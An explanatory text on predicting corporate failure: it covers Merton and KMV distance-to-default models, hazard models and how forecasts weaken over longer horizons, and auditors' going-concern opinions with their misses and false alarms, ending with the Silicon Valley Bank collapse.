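E = V·N(d₁) − e^(−rT)·F·N(d₂), where

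d₁ = [ln(V/F) + (r + ½σ_V²)T] / (σ_V√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ_V√T.

E is the market value of the shares, V the value of the assets, F the debt due after T years, r the interest rate and σ_V the volatility of the assets. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A second equation connects the volatility of the shares, σ_E, to that of the assets:

σ_E = (V/E)·N(d₁)·σ_V.

Because V is larger than E, the shares are more volatile than the assets. The less a firm has left after its debts, the more volatile its shares are. An analyst can observe E, F and r and estimate σ_E from past share prices, which leaves two equations with two unknowns, V and σ_V.

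KMV maintained that solving the equations directly gives bad results. It started from a guess at σ_V and used the first equation to find V for every day of the previous year. It then measured the volatility of that series of values, put the result back in as a better guess and repeated the process until the answer stopped changing. With V and σ_V known, the distance to default is

DD = [ln(V/F) + (μ − ½σ_V²)T] / (σ_V√T),

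where μ is the expected growth rate of the assets. Merton's model then gives the probability of default as N(−DD).

### A simpler version that works as well

To find out how much of this method was necessary, Bharath and Shumway kept the last formula but replaced the solved values with rough guesses. They set asset value equal to shares plus debt, E + F, and assumed that the assets would grow at the rate the shares returned over the past year. They set the volatility of the debt at 5% plus a quarter of the volatility of the shares. For asset volatility, they averaged the share and debt volatilities, weighted by the amounts of shares and debt. They admit that these choices are somewhat arbitrary.

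Take a firm with shares worth 40, debts of 60, share volatility of 60% and a past-year return of 5%. Its debt volatility is 5% + 0.25 × 60% = 20%. Its asset volatility is therefore 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. Over one year,

DD = [ln(100/60) + 0.05 − ½(0.36)²] / 0.36 = 1.38,

which corresponds to a default probability of about 8%. The table shows what happens as the firm gets into trouble while its debt stays at 60. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

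| Firm | Asset value | Asset volatility | Distance to default | Default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100 | 36% | 1.38 | 8% |
| Shares fall in value to 20 | 80 | 30% | 0.98 | 16% |
| Share volatility rises to 90% | 80 | 43% | 0.57 | 29% |
| Past-year return is −50% | 80 | 43% | −0.71 | 76% |

More than half of the total rise comes from the last step, which assumes that a firm whose shares halved last year will see its assets shrink at a similar pace next year. This assumption is economically dubious, but past returns help to rank firms. When Bharath and Shumway set the full model's growth rate to the interest rate instead, fewer of the defaulting firms ranked in its riskiest tenth.

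The shortcut's numbers differ from the full model's. Solving Merton's two equations for the starting firm, with interest and growth both at 5%, gives an asset volatility of about 25% and a default probability of 2.3%, less than a third of the shortcut's figure. A lender deciding how much to charge for a loan therefore can't treat the two as interchangeable. But ranking firms from safe to risky requires only the right order, which is what Bharath and Shumway tested.

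Their data covered US listed firms from 1980 to 2003 and included 1,449 defaults. Each quarter they sorted the firms into ten equal groups by estimated risk and counted the defaults in each group.

| Firms sorted by | Share of defaults in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Full model, with KMV's iteration | 64.9% |
| Full model, equations solved directly | 65.1% |
| Simplified version | 65.8% |
| Profit relative to assets | 46.8% |
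| Past-year share return, relative to the market | 44.4% |
| Market value of shares | 35.7% |

The gap between the simplified version and KMV's iteration is 13 defaults. The published paper, *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* (Bharath and Shumway, 2008), found that the simplified measure did slightly better than both the full measure and a purely statistical model with the same inputs. So the theory contributed the choice of debt and volatility as the things to measure and a good formula for combining them, but solving the equations exactly did not improve the ranking.

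Merton's model also leaves out useful information. Several other variables, including profits and past returns, improved the forecast. A statistical model that combined them with the simplified measure put 76.8% of the defaults from 1991 to 2003 in its riskiest tenth of firms, compared with 70.3% for the simplified measure alone. Adding the full Merton probability raised the combined model's share to 77.1%, a gain of two or three defaults out of 842.

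Kealhofer and Kurbat of KMV argued in *Predictive Merton* that adding other indicators, as critics wanted, did not improve on KMV's predictions. Both sides could be right, because Bharath and Shumway found the commercial product too expensive to buy and tested a reconstruction instead. For 80 firms whose KMV ratings a magazine had published, the rank correlation between those ratings and the reconstruction was 0.79, so the two were close but not equivalent.

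Moody's KMV (2006), as KMV was called after the rating agency Moody's bought it, listed some of the ways its model differed from Merton's. Merton's model sets the default point at total debt, while KMV estimated the point from experience. KMV also modelled the volatility of newly floated firms separately, because their shares are so unstable that the usual method overstates their risk.

These adjustments may matter more than the option theory. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) reports a 2006 comparison on 542 US companies, in which a KMV-type model had an accuracy ratio of 0.801 and a basic Merton model had 0.652. The accuracy ratio rescales the area under the ROC curve so that random guessing scores zero, and the two results correspond to areas of 0.90 and 0.83. KMV's table of past default frequencies can't explain the gap, because converting distances into probabilities leaves the firms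 in the same order, and the accuracy ratio depends only on order. The gain must come from measuring the distance better.

### Following every firm through time

The early accounting studies used one set of figures per firm, which throws away information about false alarms. Suppose a firm makes losses in 1990, 1991 and 1992 and goes bankrupt in 1993. A study that uses only its last accounts records one year of losses, followed by bankruptcy. But the firm also made losses in 1990 and 1991 and survived the following year both times, so only one of its three years of losses was followed by bankruptcy within a year.

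Tyler Shumway's *hazard model* uses all three years. A hazard is the probability that a firm fails in a given period if it has survived until then. The model can take the same logistic form as Ohlson's. The main change is that each firm contributes one observation for every period in which it exists, recorded as "survived" until the period in which it fails. Because the sample contains healthy years in their natural proportion, the model also avoids the inflated failure probabilities that come from pairing each failed firm with one survivor.

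*Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately* (Shumway, 2001) re-examined the accounting ratios in earlier models and found that about half were not statistically significant predictors. A ratio can fail that test because others in the model already contain the same information, so a rejected ratio may still be useful by itself. Three market measures were strongly related to bankruptcy: the total value of a firm's shares, their past return, and the part of their volatility not caused by movements of the whole market. A model combining these with the better accounting ratios forecast more accurately than the alternatives on data not used to fit it.

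Other researchers have confirmed that combining accounting ratios with market measures works. *On The Prediction Of Financial Distress For UK firms* found that a hazard model using both was more accurate than the Z-score or market measures alone. William Beaver returned to the subject with Maureen McNichols and Jung-Wu Rhie, using US data for 1962 to 2002. According to Gardiner (2005), market measures alone placed 92% of bankrupt firms in the riskiest 30% up to 1993, and 93% afterwards. Adding accounting ratios raised the figure for the earlier period to 96% but did not change the later one.

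However, flagging three firms in ten is a very loose test. If 1% of firms fail in a year and the test catches 93% of them, only 3.1% of the flagged firms fail.

Accounting data and share prices seem to weaken as predictors at different times. *Accounting and corporate failure* (Correia, 2025), the most recent long comparison, examined bankruptcies from 1980 to 2023. The predictive power of accounting models has been stable in recent decades, while that of share prices has risen modestly. When one source predicted less well, the other often compensated, so a forecaster who dropped the less accurate source would lose that protection.

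### How quickly the warning fades

Campbell and colleagues used a monthly hazard model to measure how forecasts of corporate failure weaken as the horizon lengthens. They combined accounting and market data, often within one ratio. For example, they divided profits by the market value of a firm's assets instead of their book value. They fitted the model separately for failures in the coming month and for failures 6, 12, 24 and 36 months ahead.

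Their measure of success is the *pseudo-R²*. To calculate it, take the probability that a model gave to what actually happened to each firm in each month, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. Call the total L₁ for the model and L₀ for a forecast that gives every firm the same average probability. Then

pseudo-R² = 1 − L₁/L₀.

A model that does no better than the average scores 0, and one that is always certain and right scores 1. The score is not the share of failures that the model catches.

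| Forecast of failure | Coming month | 6 months later | 12 months later | 24 months later | 36 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.312 | 0.188 | 0.114 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Distance to default alone | 0.159 | – | 0.066 | – | 0.026 |

Explanatory power is nearly two thirds lower at a horizon of 12 months, and 86% lower at three years. The columns cover different sets of firms, since many firms disappear through mergers and other causes, but Campbell and colleagues found much the same decline among firms with data at every horizon.

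The 0.312 figure deserves distrust because much of it comes from firms that are already collapsing. In the month before a bankruptcy, the typical firm's shares fell 17% and traded at just under a dollar. Campbell and colleagues' heart-attack comparison refers to this situation, in which the warning comes too late for most lenders.

Although distance to default was designed to forecast a year ahead, it loses explanatory power at longer horizons about as fast as the combined model does, and it explains only 51 to 59% as much at each horizon tested. Adding it to the combined model raises the 12-month score only from 0.114 to 0.117, because the model already contains debt and volatility, the measure's main inputs.

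The signals lose weight at very different rates as the model forecasts further ahead. The next table shows each signal's weight in the model as a percentage of its weight for the coming month.

| Signal | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to market value of assets | 61% | 42% | 27% | 19% |
| Share return over the past year | 106% | 97% | 76% | 35% |
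| Profit relative to market value of assets | 81% | 68% | 45% | 47% |
| Cash relative to market value of assets | 100% | 89% | 57% | 59% |
| Volatility of shares | 86% | 95% | 103% | 90% |
| Market value relative to book value | 87% | 139% | 200% | 231% |

High debt is the strongest signal when failure is near, but it loses weight fastest as forecasts look further ahead. Debt is measured here against market value, so it shoots up when the share price collapses, and a collapse predicts failure next month better than failure in three years. Past returns keep nearly all their weight in forecasts up to a year ahead and then fade, while the weight of volatility barely changes. The ratio of market value to book value and the size of the firm both gain weight in longer forecasts. Size has the expected effect, with smaller firms more likely to fail, only in forecasts at least 12 months ahead.

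The signals that predict failure long in advance are slow-moving traits. A small company with erratic shares and a price far above its book value was probably much the same a year ago and probably will be next year. Such traits help lenders identify fragile firms early, but because the traits hardly change, lenders can't use them to predict when a firm will fail. Signals that change shortly before failure help with timing but give little warning. A lender who wants both needs to identify the fragile firms first, then watch them for the quicker signals.

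Long-range forecasts can still be useful for that first step. Campbell and colleagues used their 12-month model to rank firms each January from 1981 to 2003. In averages that gave larger firms more weight, the riskiest 1% had an estimated 0.80% chance of failing in a particular month a year later, about 70 times the 0.011% chance for the safest 5%. But even at 0.80% a month, only about 9% of the riskiest group would fail over a full year, so treating the ranking as a prediction of bankruptcy would produce mostly false alarms.

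Merton's favourite cases suggest a lead time of months. Shares in the copier maker Xerox peaked at $29.75 on 21 March 2000 and ended the year at $4.63. Moody's cut the company's debt to junk status on 1 December. Carr reports that none of the popular credit models predicted the downgrade, but Merton's had signalled trouble because the share price was falling. Merton told Mitchell that his model also detected trouble at Enron, WorldCom and Polaroid, which the traditional models caught too late. These successes helped persuade banks to adopt the method.

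These cases are weaker evidence than the large samples, because Merton chose companies already famous for their troubles. A fair test would also count companies whose shares fell as far and then recovered, such as Xerox. The warning was right about Xerox's downgrade and the loss on its bonds, some of which fell to a third of face value, but anyone who took it as a forecast of bankruptcy would have been wrong.

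### When prices mislead

Warnings based on market prices are less reliable when investors misprice risk. If investors priced the risk of failure correctly, shares in distressed firms should on average earn at least as much as other shares, to compensate for that risk. But Campbell and colleagues found that between 1981 and 2003 the riskiest 1% of shares returned 16.1 percentage points a year less than the market, while the safest 5% returned 3.3 points more.

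Holding the safest tenth of shares and betting against the riskiest tenth would have earned 9.7% a year. Distressed shares swing so widely that luck could just about explain this return. After adjustment for three standard risk factors, the return was 22.7%, far more than chance would explain. Adjusting also for the tendency of falling shares to keep falling roughly halved it to 12.1%, which was still statistically significant.

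The obvious explanation is that distressed shares were overpriced. Investors could have known which firms were in danger, because each year's ranking used only information available at the time. The effect was stronger in shares that few analysts followed and that were hard to trade, where pricing errors are expensive to correct. An overpriced share makes the firm's estimated distance to default too large, so the firm looks safer than it is.

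Another possible explanation is a change in who owned the stocks. In a 2006 version of the paper, Campbell and colleagues noted that distressed stocks did badly when large institutions were increasing their share of the market. Institutions tend to avoid such companies, so their growing influence may have pushed the prices down. In that case, the stocks need not have been overpriced to begin with, and some of their later fall would not reflect news about the firms.

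Prices also move for reasons that affect every company at once. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Default Risk Among Australian Listed Corporations* (2015) applied a basic Merton model to the country's listed non-financial companies. During the 2008 crisis, the median distance to default fell to about two and a half standard deviations, as share prices dropped and volatility rose across the market. Anyone using a fixed cutoff would suddenly have received many more warnings. These extra warnings would have been partly justified, because failures rose from 1.1% of firms in 2007 to a peak of 2.5% in 2009, but the great majority of firms still did not fail.

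The Australian model tracked the national failure rate fairly well, which was its main purpose, but it was less good at identifying which firms would fail, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72. The estimated default probability averaged about 12% for companies in the year before they failed, compared with 1.5% for the others. A warning threshold of 50% would have missed most of the failing companies.

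The probability of default can also be estimated from the market prices of debt, but the estimates are usually too high. A *credit default swap* works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, known as the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. If the spread is 2% and a default would destroy 60% of the debt's value, the premium equals the expected loss when the yearly probability of default is about 2/60, or 3.3%. The true probability is usually lower, because sellers also want payment for bearing the risk. Estimates from bond yields have a similar bias, because investors demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell.

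Swap and share prices agree less than one might expect about default risk. In 3,833 observations, Bharath and Shumway found that the full Merton probability explained 10% of the variation in swap-implied default probabilities, and the simplified one explained 26%. Adding size, debt, volatility and past returns raised this to 40%. *Vault as a credit instrument* found a closer match for the KMV-type model, which typically explained 48% of the variation in spreads between companies. Its typical error was still a third of a percentage point, which may be more than a safe company's whole spread. These comparisons measure how well one price predicts another, so where the two disagree, only a count of later defaults can show which was more accurate.

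Most firms have no market prices to use, because they are private and have neither traded shares nor credit default swaps. Bitetto, Filomeni and Modina (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Unlisted*, tried to estimate market-based default probabilities for 10,136 small and medium-sized Italian firms, using data from 2012 to 2014. They calculated the default probability of 40 listed Italian companies with Merton's model. They then used a neural network to group listed and unlisted firms with similar accounts, and assigned each unlisted firm the probability of its listed peers.

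Adding the probability borrowed from listed peers to 22 accounting ratios significantly improved forecasts of which firms would fall at least 180 days behind on their loans. Bitetto and colleagues think the peers' share prices reflect risks that similar firms share, and do so sooner than accounts. Those prices can show that conditions are getting worse for a whole group of similar firms, but they are unlikely to move if just one unlisted firm is losing its main customer or hiding its losses.

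## What auditors' going-concern opinions show

Auditors may notice problems in a company that its share price does not reveal. They are outside accountants who check a company's accounts for the people who rely on those accounts. They read the board's minutes, question the company's lawyers and check whether the company is keeping to the terms of its loans. If they seriously doubt that the company can stay in business, they have to publish a *going-concern opinion*. Blay, Moon and Paterson (2016), in *There's No Place Like Home*, describe the opinion as generally the first public signal of failure that draws on private information.

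American auditors have given no going-concern warning before about half of bankruptcies, and only about one in ten of the companies they did warn about filed for bankruptcy within a year. They have this record even though they see more than the published accounts, which ought to make their warnings better than a formula based on those accounts.

### What an auditor must judge

Accountants normally prepare accounts assuming that the company is a *going concern*, meaning that it will keep trading and pay its debts as usual. The assumption affects the figures, because a machine may be worth far more in a working factory than at an auction.

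Auditors of US listed companies follow the standards of a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under *AS 2415*, whose text dates from the late 1980s, an auditor first considers whether events such as repeated losses, a loan default or the loss of a main customer could together raise "substantial doubt" about the company's survival. If so, the auditor judges whether management's plans to sell assets, borrow, cut spending or issue shares are likely to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph saying so to the audit report. The paragraph can't be conditional, so an auditor may not write, for example, that there will be substantial doubt unless the company finds a lender.

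The standard sets no probability at which doubt becomes substantial. It also doesn't require auditors to perform procedures solely to look for such doubt, because the rest of the audit is supposed to reveal it.

An auditor's going-concern warning covers more than bankruptcy. A company normally raises going-concern doubts if it can't pay its debts without selling substantial assets outside its ordinary business, restructuring its debts or making changes that outsiders force on it. Suppose an auditor issues a warning and the company survives by selling half its factories. The warning was arguably right, but a researcher who counts only bankruptcies will record a false alarm.

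US managers must also judge every quarter whether the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due in the year after it issues its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern* (2020). They start by ignoring any rescue plan that they haven't fully carried out. If substantial doubt exists, they must disclose it.

The year that auditors assess starts earlier than the year that managers assess, so the auditor's opinion gives less warning. The table applies the rules to accounts dated 31 December 2027 that a company approves and publishes on 1 March 2028.

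| Who judges | Period covered | Time left after publication |
|---|---|---|
| US auditor | Up to 31 December 2028 | 10 months at most |
| US management | Up to 1 March 2029 | 12 months |
| Auditor under the old international standard | At least to 31 December 2028 | At least 10 months |
| Auditor under the revised international standard | At least to 1 March 2029 | At least 12 months |

### The revised international standard

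Many other countries base their rules on International Standard on Auditing 570, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) revised after corporate failures raised questions about auditors' work. The new version applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies the first reports under it will appear in early 2028.

The longer period is one of several changes. Auditors will have to test management's assessment even when nothing seems wrong, and look for signs that management's judgements are biased. *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern*, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), also requires them to identify threats to the company before they consider management's plans for dealing with those threats. Auditors who hear the plans first may never record the threats.

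Auditors will also have to address going concern in almost every report. An auditor who finds no serious threat will have to say so and add that this conclusion is "not a guarantee" of survival. Previously, readers had to infer the conclusion from the auditor's silence. The change may not reduce the number of misses, but it will make each one harder to overlook.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2026) published a matching UK standard on 30 April 2026. It has the same start date as the international version, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC finalises overhaul of fraud and going concern auditing standards* (2026).

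The United States has not changed its rule. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, which covers events up to November 2026, lists possible amendments to AS 2415, including closer alignment with the international standard. PCAOB staff are still evaluating comments and drawing up a project plan. An earlier PCAOB page described the staff as developing a proposal, so the project seems to have returned to an earlier stage.

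### Misses and false alarms in the United States

Between 40% and 50% of the companies that filed for bankruptcy after 1988 had no going-concern paragraph in their last audit report, according to a 2012 article quoted in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bankruptcy and Filing the 10-K*. The same article reports that 12 of the 20 largest US bankruptcies in 2001 and 2002 were at companies with an "unqualified" opinion on their last accounts. This second figure may overstate how often auditors gave no warning, because an unqualified opinion means that the auditor accepted the accounts as fair, and it can still include a going-concern paragraph.

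The Institute's data cover companies that went bankrupt between January 2009 and February 2013. Of the 405 it examined, only 188 had published their annual accounts within a year of the year-end and before the bankruptcy. The consultancy BearingPoint, for example, filed for bankruptcy in February 2009 but didn't publish its 2008 accounts until June. Among the 188 companies, the four largest audit firms missed 43% of the bankruptcies and smaller audit firms missed 20%. The smaller firms weren't necessarily better at the job, because the largest firms audit larger companies, which file for bankruptcy sooner after publishing their accounts and are more likely to be reorganising than liquidating. Smaller firms may also warn more often, and a sample of only bankrupt companies can't show how many false alarms they raised.

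Blay and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which about 10% of companies with a going-concern opinion filed for bankruptcy within a year, so the opinions had a precision of about 10%. Audit researchers often call this a 90% error rate, meaning 90% of the warnings were false alarms. That figure can't be compared with the Z-score's 3% error rate in Altman's original sample, which is the share of surviving companies that were wrongly flagged.

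The problems an auditor mentions can help readers identify the more serious warnings. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* (2020) found that, among clients of audit firms outside the largest few, bankruptcy was more likely when the auditor disclosed liquidity and solvency problems. Most going-concern opinions repeat an earlier warning. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, which covers more than 6,700 annual reports for the 2025 financial year, finds that 19.6% carried a going-concern opinion and that over 70% of these repeated one from the year before.

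Auditors therefore flag about 1,300 companies a year. If 1% of the 6,700 companies failed and auditors caught half of them, about 34 of the 1,300 warnings would be correct, a precision of 2.6%. The 1% is an assumption, so the real precision could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be near 10% when auditors flag a fifth of all companies.

The flagged companies are mostly very small. Auditors gave going-concern opinions to 36% of the smaller companies and 0.3% of those in the largest class. Many small companies keep operating for years with the opinion. Bridgetech Holdings, one of the American Bankruptcy Institute's examples, had no assets and $10 million of liabilities when it filed for bankruptcy in 2011. It later changed its name to Global Seafood Holdings and was still operating at the end of 2014, although it had never earned any revenue.

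Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* (2022) followed the companies that received an opinion for the 2019 financial year into the next one.

| Status a year later | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another going-concern opinion | 950 | 67% |
| Clean opinion | 264 | 19% |
| No audited annual report | 209 | 15% |

The companies in the last row include some that failed and probably others that merged or left the stock market. Those in the largest group were still trading but still in trouble. If we judge auditors only by counting bankruptcies, every company in that group counts as an auditor's mistake.

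### Warnings that nobody published

Most of this research covers listed companies in the United States. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman collected the accounts of 572 Dutch organisations, most of them private, that went bankrupt between 2012 and 2020 and had been legally required to have an audit in at least one of the three previous years.

Only 62 of the 572 bankrupt companies had filed an audit opinion for the year before bankruptcy. Of those opinions, 39 contained no going-concern warning, a miss rate of 63%. The other 23 contained one, so auditors had warned of only 4% of all the bankruptcies. Creditors were far more likely to find no opinion (510 companies) than one without a warning (39).

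In some cases the auditor saw the danger before the bankruptcy. Deloitte privately warned the managers of the clothing company Mexx in June 2014, more than eight months before it went bankrupt, but the public register received only unaudited accounts for 2013. Partner Logistics, another of Bosman's cases, filed draft accounts in January 2012 and disclosed in them that the auditor was still considering what to write about the company's survival. The company went bankrupt that June.

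Bosman concludes that late or missing accounts are a warning sign. They may be, but the evidence from the final year is weaker than it looks, because Dutch organisations had twelve months to file. One that failed six months after its year-end had not yet missed the deadline. The accounts for the year before that are stronger evidence, since 44% of the organisations filed them late, incomplete or not at all. But there is no comparison group of survivors, so we can't tell how many sound Dutch companies also file late.

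The same study shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator and the start of the measurement period. Bosman reports two miss rates for the same 39 misses, which are 63% of the opinions filed before a bankruptcy but only 0.03% of all opinions without a warning.

Bosman measured false alarms using 2,716 going-concern opinions for 2012 to 2018. Only 20 of the organisations went bankrupt within 12 months of the date on the accounts, so over 99% of the opinions were false alarms by that measure. But the organisations in the study that filed accounts did so an average of 295 days after that date, which would have left a typical reader about ten weeks of the 12 months. Within 36 months, 213 had gone bankrupt, which lowers the false alarm share to 92%.

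Before the pandemic, Dutch auditors issued going-concern opinions in only 2 to 3% of audits. Bankruptcy was rarer still, at 0.31% of audits, so a cautious auditor's warnings would mostly have been false alarms. But an organisation that received one was roughly eight times as likely as average to go bankrupt within three years.

### Auditors against statistical models

Altman and Thomas McGough compared auditors with the Z-score in 1974, using companies that had gone bankrupt in the early 1970s. The score predicted 82% of the bankruptcies from the companies' last accounts. Auditors had raised going-concern doubts about fewer than half of the companies.

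That result seems to favour the formula, but the comparison covered only failures, so it left out the false alarms.

The table uses the 82% for the model and 45% for auditors, and adds invented false alarm rates of 18% and 2%.

| | Model | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 82% | 45% |
| Survivors wrongly flagged | 18% | 2% |
| Total errors, 100 failures and 100 survivors | 36 | 57 |
| Total errors, 100 failures and 9,900 survivors | 1,800 | 253 |
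| Precision, 100 failures and 9,900 survivors | 4.4% | 18.5% |

In the balanced sample, the model makes fewer mistakes than the auditors. With a realistic base rate it makes seven times as many as they do, although neither method has changed. Misses usually cost more than false alarms, so the two shouldn't be counted equally. The model misses 37 fewer failures but raises 1,584 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss costs at least 43 times as much as a false alarm. For the banks in the ZETA study the ratio was 35, so the auditors would have been slightly better.

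William Hopwood, James McKeown and Jane Mutchler made this kind of correction in 1994. They used realistic proportions of bankrupt companies and separated companies that already showed financial stress from those that did not. The distinction matters because some companies fail with healthy-looking accounts, for example after a fraud, and neither an auditor's opinion nor a financial ratio is likely to reveal the risk. After these corrections, the model no longer outperformed the auditors, and neither predicted bankruptcy well.

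Using US data from 1996 to 2015, Gutiérrez, Krupa and colleagues found no difference in predictive power between going-concern opinions alone and a default model with financial ratios (*Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*). This is a respectable result for auditors, because their opinion is only a yes or no, while a model can rank thousands of companies by risk.

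The opinions and the models also caught partly different companies, and adding the opinions improved several ratio-based models. Auditors therefore seem to know something the ratios leave out. When both are available, a lender has little reason to rely on only one.

### Why auditors stay silent

Companies pay their own auditors, and a company that dislikes a warning can hire a different auditor the next year. The same problem arises with outside audits of AI developers.

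There is only weak evidence for the suspicion that fees discourage auditors from issuing going-concern opinions. Blay and colleagues point out that a failing client is unlikely to pay much in future fees, so an auditor gains little by protecting it. In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between the fees that distressed US companies paid their auditors and the auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions. Auditors might still face pressure in individual cases, or generally want to be known as easy to work with.

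Auditors may also fear causing the failure they warn about. A going-concern opinion can breach a loan condition, make suppliers demand cash or send customers to a competitor. *Going-concern judgments* tested this in a laboratory game. Players acting as auditors told clients whether they expected them to survive and which opinion they planned to give, and clients could then switch auditors. When a warning could bring about the failure, auditors issued fewer warnings and clients switched more often. Players in a game have much less at stake than an audit firm, but the result shows that the fear of causing a failure and the fear of losing a client can work together.

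The profession's formal defence is that the opinion isn't a forecast. Under AS 2415, auditors are "not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", and a bankruptcy soon after a clean report does not by itself mean that the audit was inadequate. This is reasonable for any one company, since a fire or a lawsuit can ruin a business a month after the auditor signs. It less convincingly explains why auditors miss half of all bankruptcies, because the accounting studies found that most failing companies deteriorate over several years. Auditors also have to judge whether a company can survive for up to a year, which is difficult without some kind of forecast.

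Other incentives encourage auditors to give a warning. Investors who lose money may sue an auditor who gave none, and a going-concern opinion offers some protection.

### A threshold that moves

These pressures fit the cost formula that applied to lenders. Suppose an unnecessary warning would cost an audit firm $1 million in lost business, while silence before a bankruptcy would cost it $4 million in lawsuits and damaged reputation. The firm minimizes its expected cost by warning when the chance of failure exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If a scandal makes courts and regulators harsher and the cost of silence rises to $9 million, the threshold falls to 10%. The firm then warns about companies with a 10% to 20% chance of failure, which would have received clean reports the year before with the same finances.

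Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Marshall Geiger, K. Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama compared audit reports on distressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. They found that after December 2001, auditors were more likely to have warned before the bankruptcy.

After 2008, auditors again became more willing to issue going-concern opinions. Politicians and journalists had complained that auditors gave too little warning before the failures of the financial crisis. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Geiger and colleagues, 2014) examined financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010. It found that auditors were significantly more likely to have warned after the crisis began, even after controlling for the companies' condition. The increase was similar at large and small audit firms. Audit Analytics' counts,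 which cover all companies, also peaked in the 2008 financial year, when 2,851 companies, or 28.2%, received a going-concern opinion. Part of that peak reflects real distress, so the comparison of similar companies is better evidence that auditors lowered their threshold for warning.

During the pandemic, the number of going-concern opinions rose in the Netherlands and fell in the United States. Dutch auditors issued 1,759 for 2020, up from 504 the year before. Yet the number of bankruptcies that Bosman identified among audited organisations fell from 70 to 35, probably because the government was supporting businesses. In the United States, the number of opinions fell to 1,261, or 17.9% of companies, the lowest in 21 years. It then rose to 1,896 in 2022 and dropped to 1,515 in 2023, according to The Trusted Professional's *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004*. Anyone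 who measured economic danger by the number of warnings would have drawn opposite conclusions about 2020 depending on the country.

Blay and colleagues found a case in which a lower threshold for issuing going-concern opinions did not reduce misses. They studied 22,862 audit reports on distressed US companies from 2001 to 2011, excluding the four largest audit firms from their main tests. Auditors were more likely to issue a first-time opinion if other auditors in their state had issued many the year before. When the state's rate was one standard deviation higher, an opinion was nearly 6% more likely.

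The local auditors' extra warnings added false alarms but did not reduce misses. If the auditors had been picking up real signs of a weak state economy, those warnings should have caught more failures. In interviews, nearly all auditors said they knew about going-concern opinions on other public companies nearby. Blay and colleagues suspect that auditors give recent local cases too much weight, though the researchers can't exclude an economic explanation. This result is a good reason not to treat a greater willingness to warn as a sign of a better auditor, as researchers often do.

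### Does the warning cause the failure?

In *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016) distinguish between two reasons why bankruptcy may follow a going-concern opinion. The auditor may have recognised a company that was going to fail anyway (*prediction*), or the opinion may have caused the failure by frightening lenders or customers (*inducement*). Beaver had earlier raised a similar concern about lenders who act on a financial ratio.

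The usual test compares flagged companies with unflagged ones that have similar accounts. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found that flagged companies were more likely to go bankrupt than other distressed companies, and treated this as confirmation of a self-fulfilling effect. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* (Vanstraelen, 2003) also found support for such an effect among Belgian companies.

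But a difference like that can arise without any inducement. Imagine 1,000 companies with identical accounts. Banks have privately refused to renew loans to 200 of them, and 30% of those 200 will fail, compared with 2.5% of the other 800. Auditors, who can see the banks' letters, flag 80% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| | Companies | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 + 80 = 240 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 21% |
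| Not flagged | 40 + 720 = 760 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 4% |

Flagged companies fail five times as often as others. The opinions caused none of these failures, but a researcher who sees only the accounts could easily conclude that they did. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* that the strong link between opinions and bankruptcies might just mean that auditors are skilled forecasters with private information. They therefore use a sensitivity analysis, which estimates the opinions' effect under different assumptions about what auditors know and researchers can't see. The more private information they assume auditors have, the smaller the estimated effect.

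Changes over time help a little. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found that the gap widened after the governance scandals of the early 2000s and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened regulation of auditors, but not after the financial crisis. The gap may have widened because lenders started to take the opinions more seriously, or because auditors became better at choosing which companies to flag.

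Bosman's figures limit how often a going-concern opinion could itself cause a bankruptcy. Three years after the warning, 92% of the flagged Dutch organisations were not bankrupt, so at most 8% can have failed because of it. That makes a general policy of silence hard to defend. Warnings could still cause a noticeable share of all bankruptcies, even if the risk from each one is small, because about half of bankrupt companies in the United States had received one. The effect is probably real for some companies, particularly those that depend on nervous lenders, but nobody has measured it well enough to put a reliable number on it.

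### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank depends on confidence more than almost any other business, because its depositors can demand their money at once. Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

Accounting rules allow a bank to record bonds at cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, the bank's parent company had about $91 billion of such bonds, and their market value was about $15 billion lower. Its total equity was about $16 billion. Anyone could find these figures in the notes to the accounts.

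KPMG signed a clean audit report for Silicon Valley Bank on 24 February 2023, with no going-concern paragraph. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day, two weeks after KPMG signed the report.

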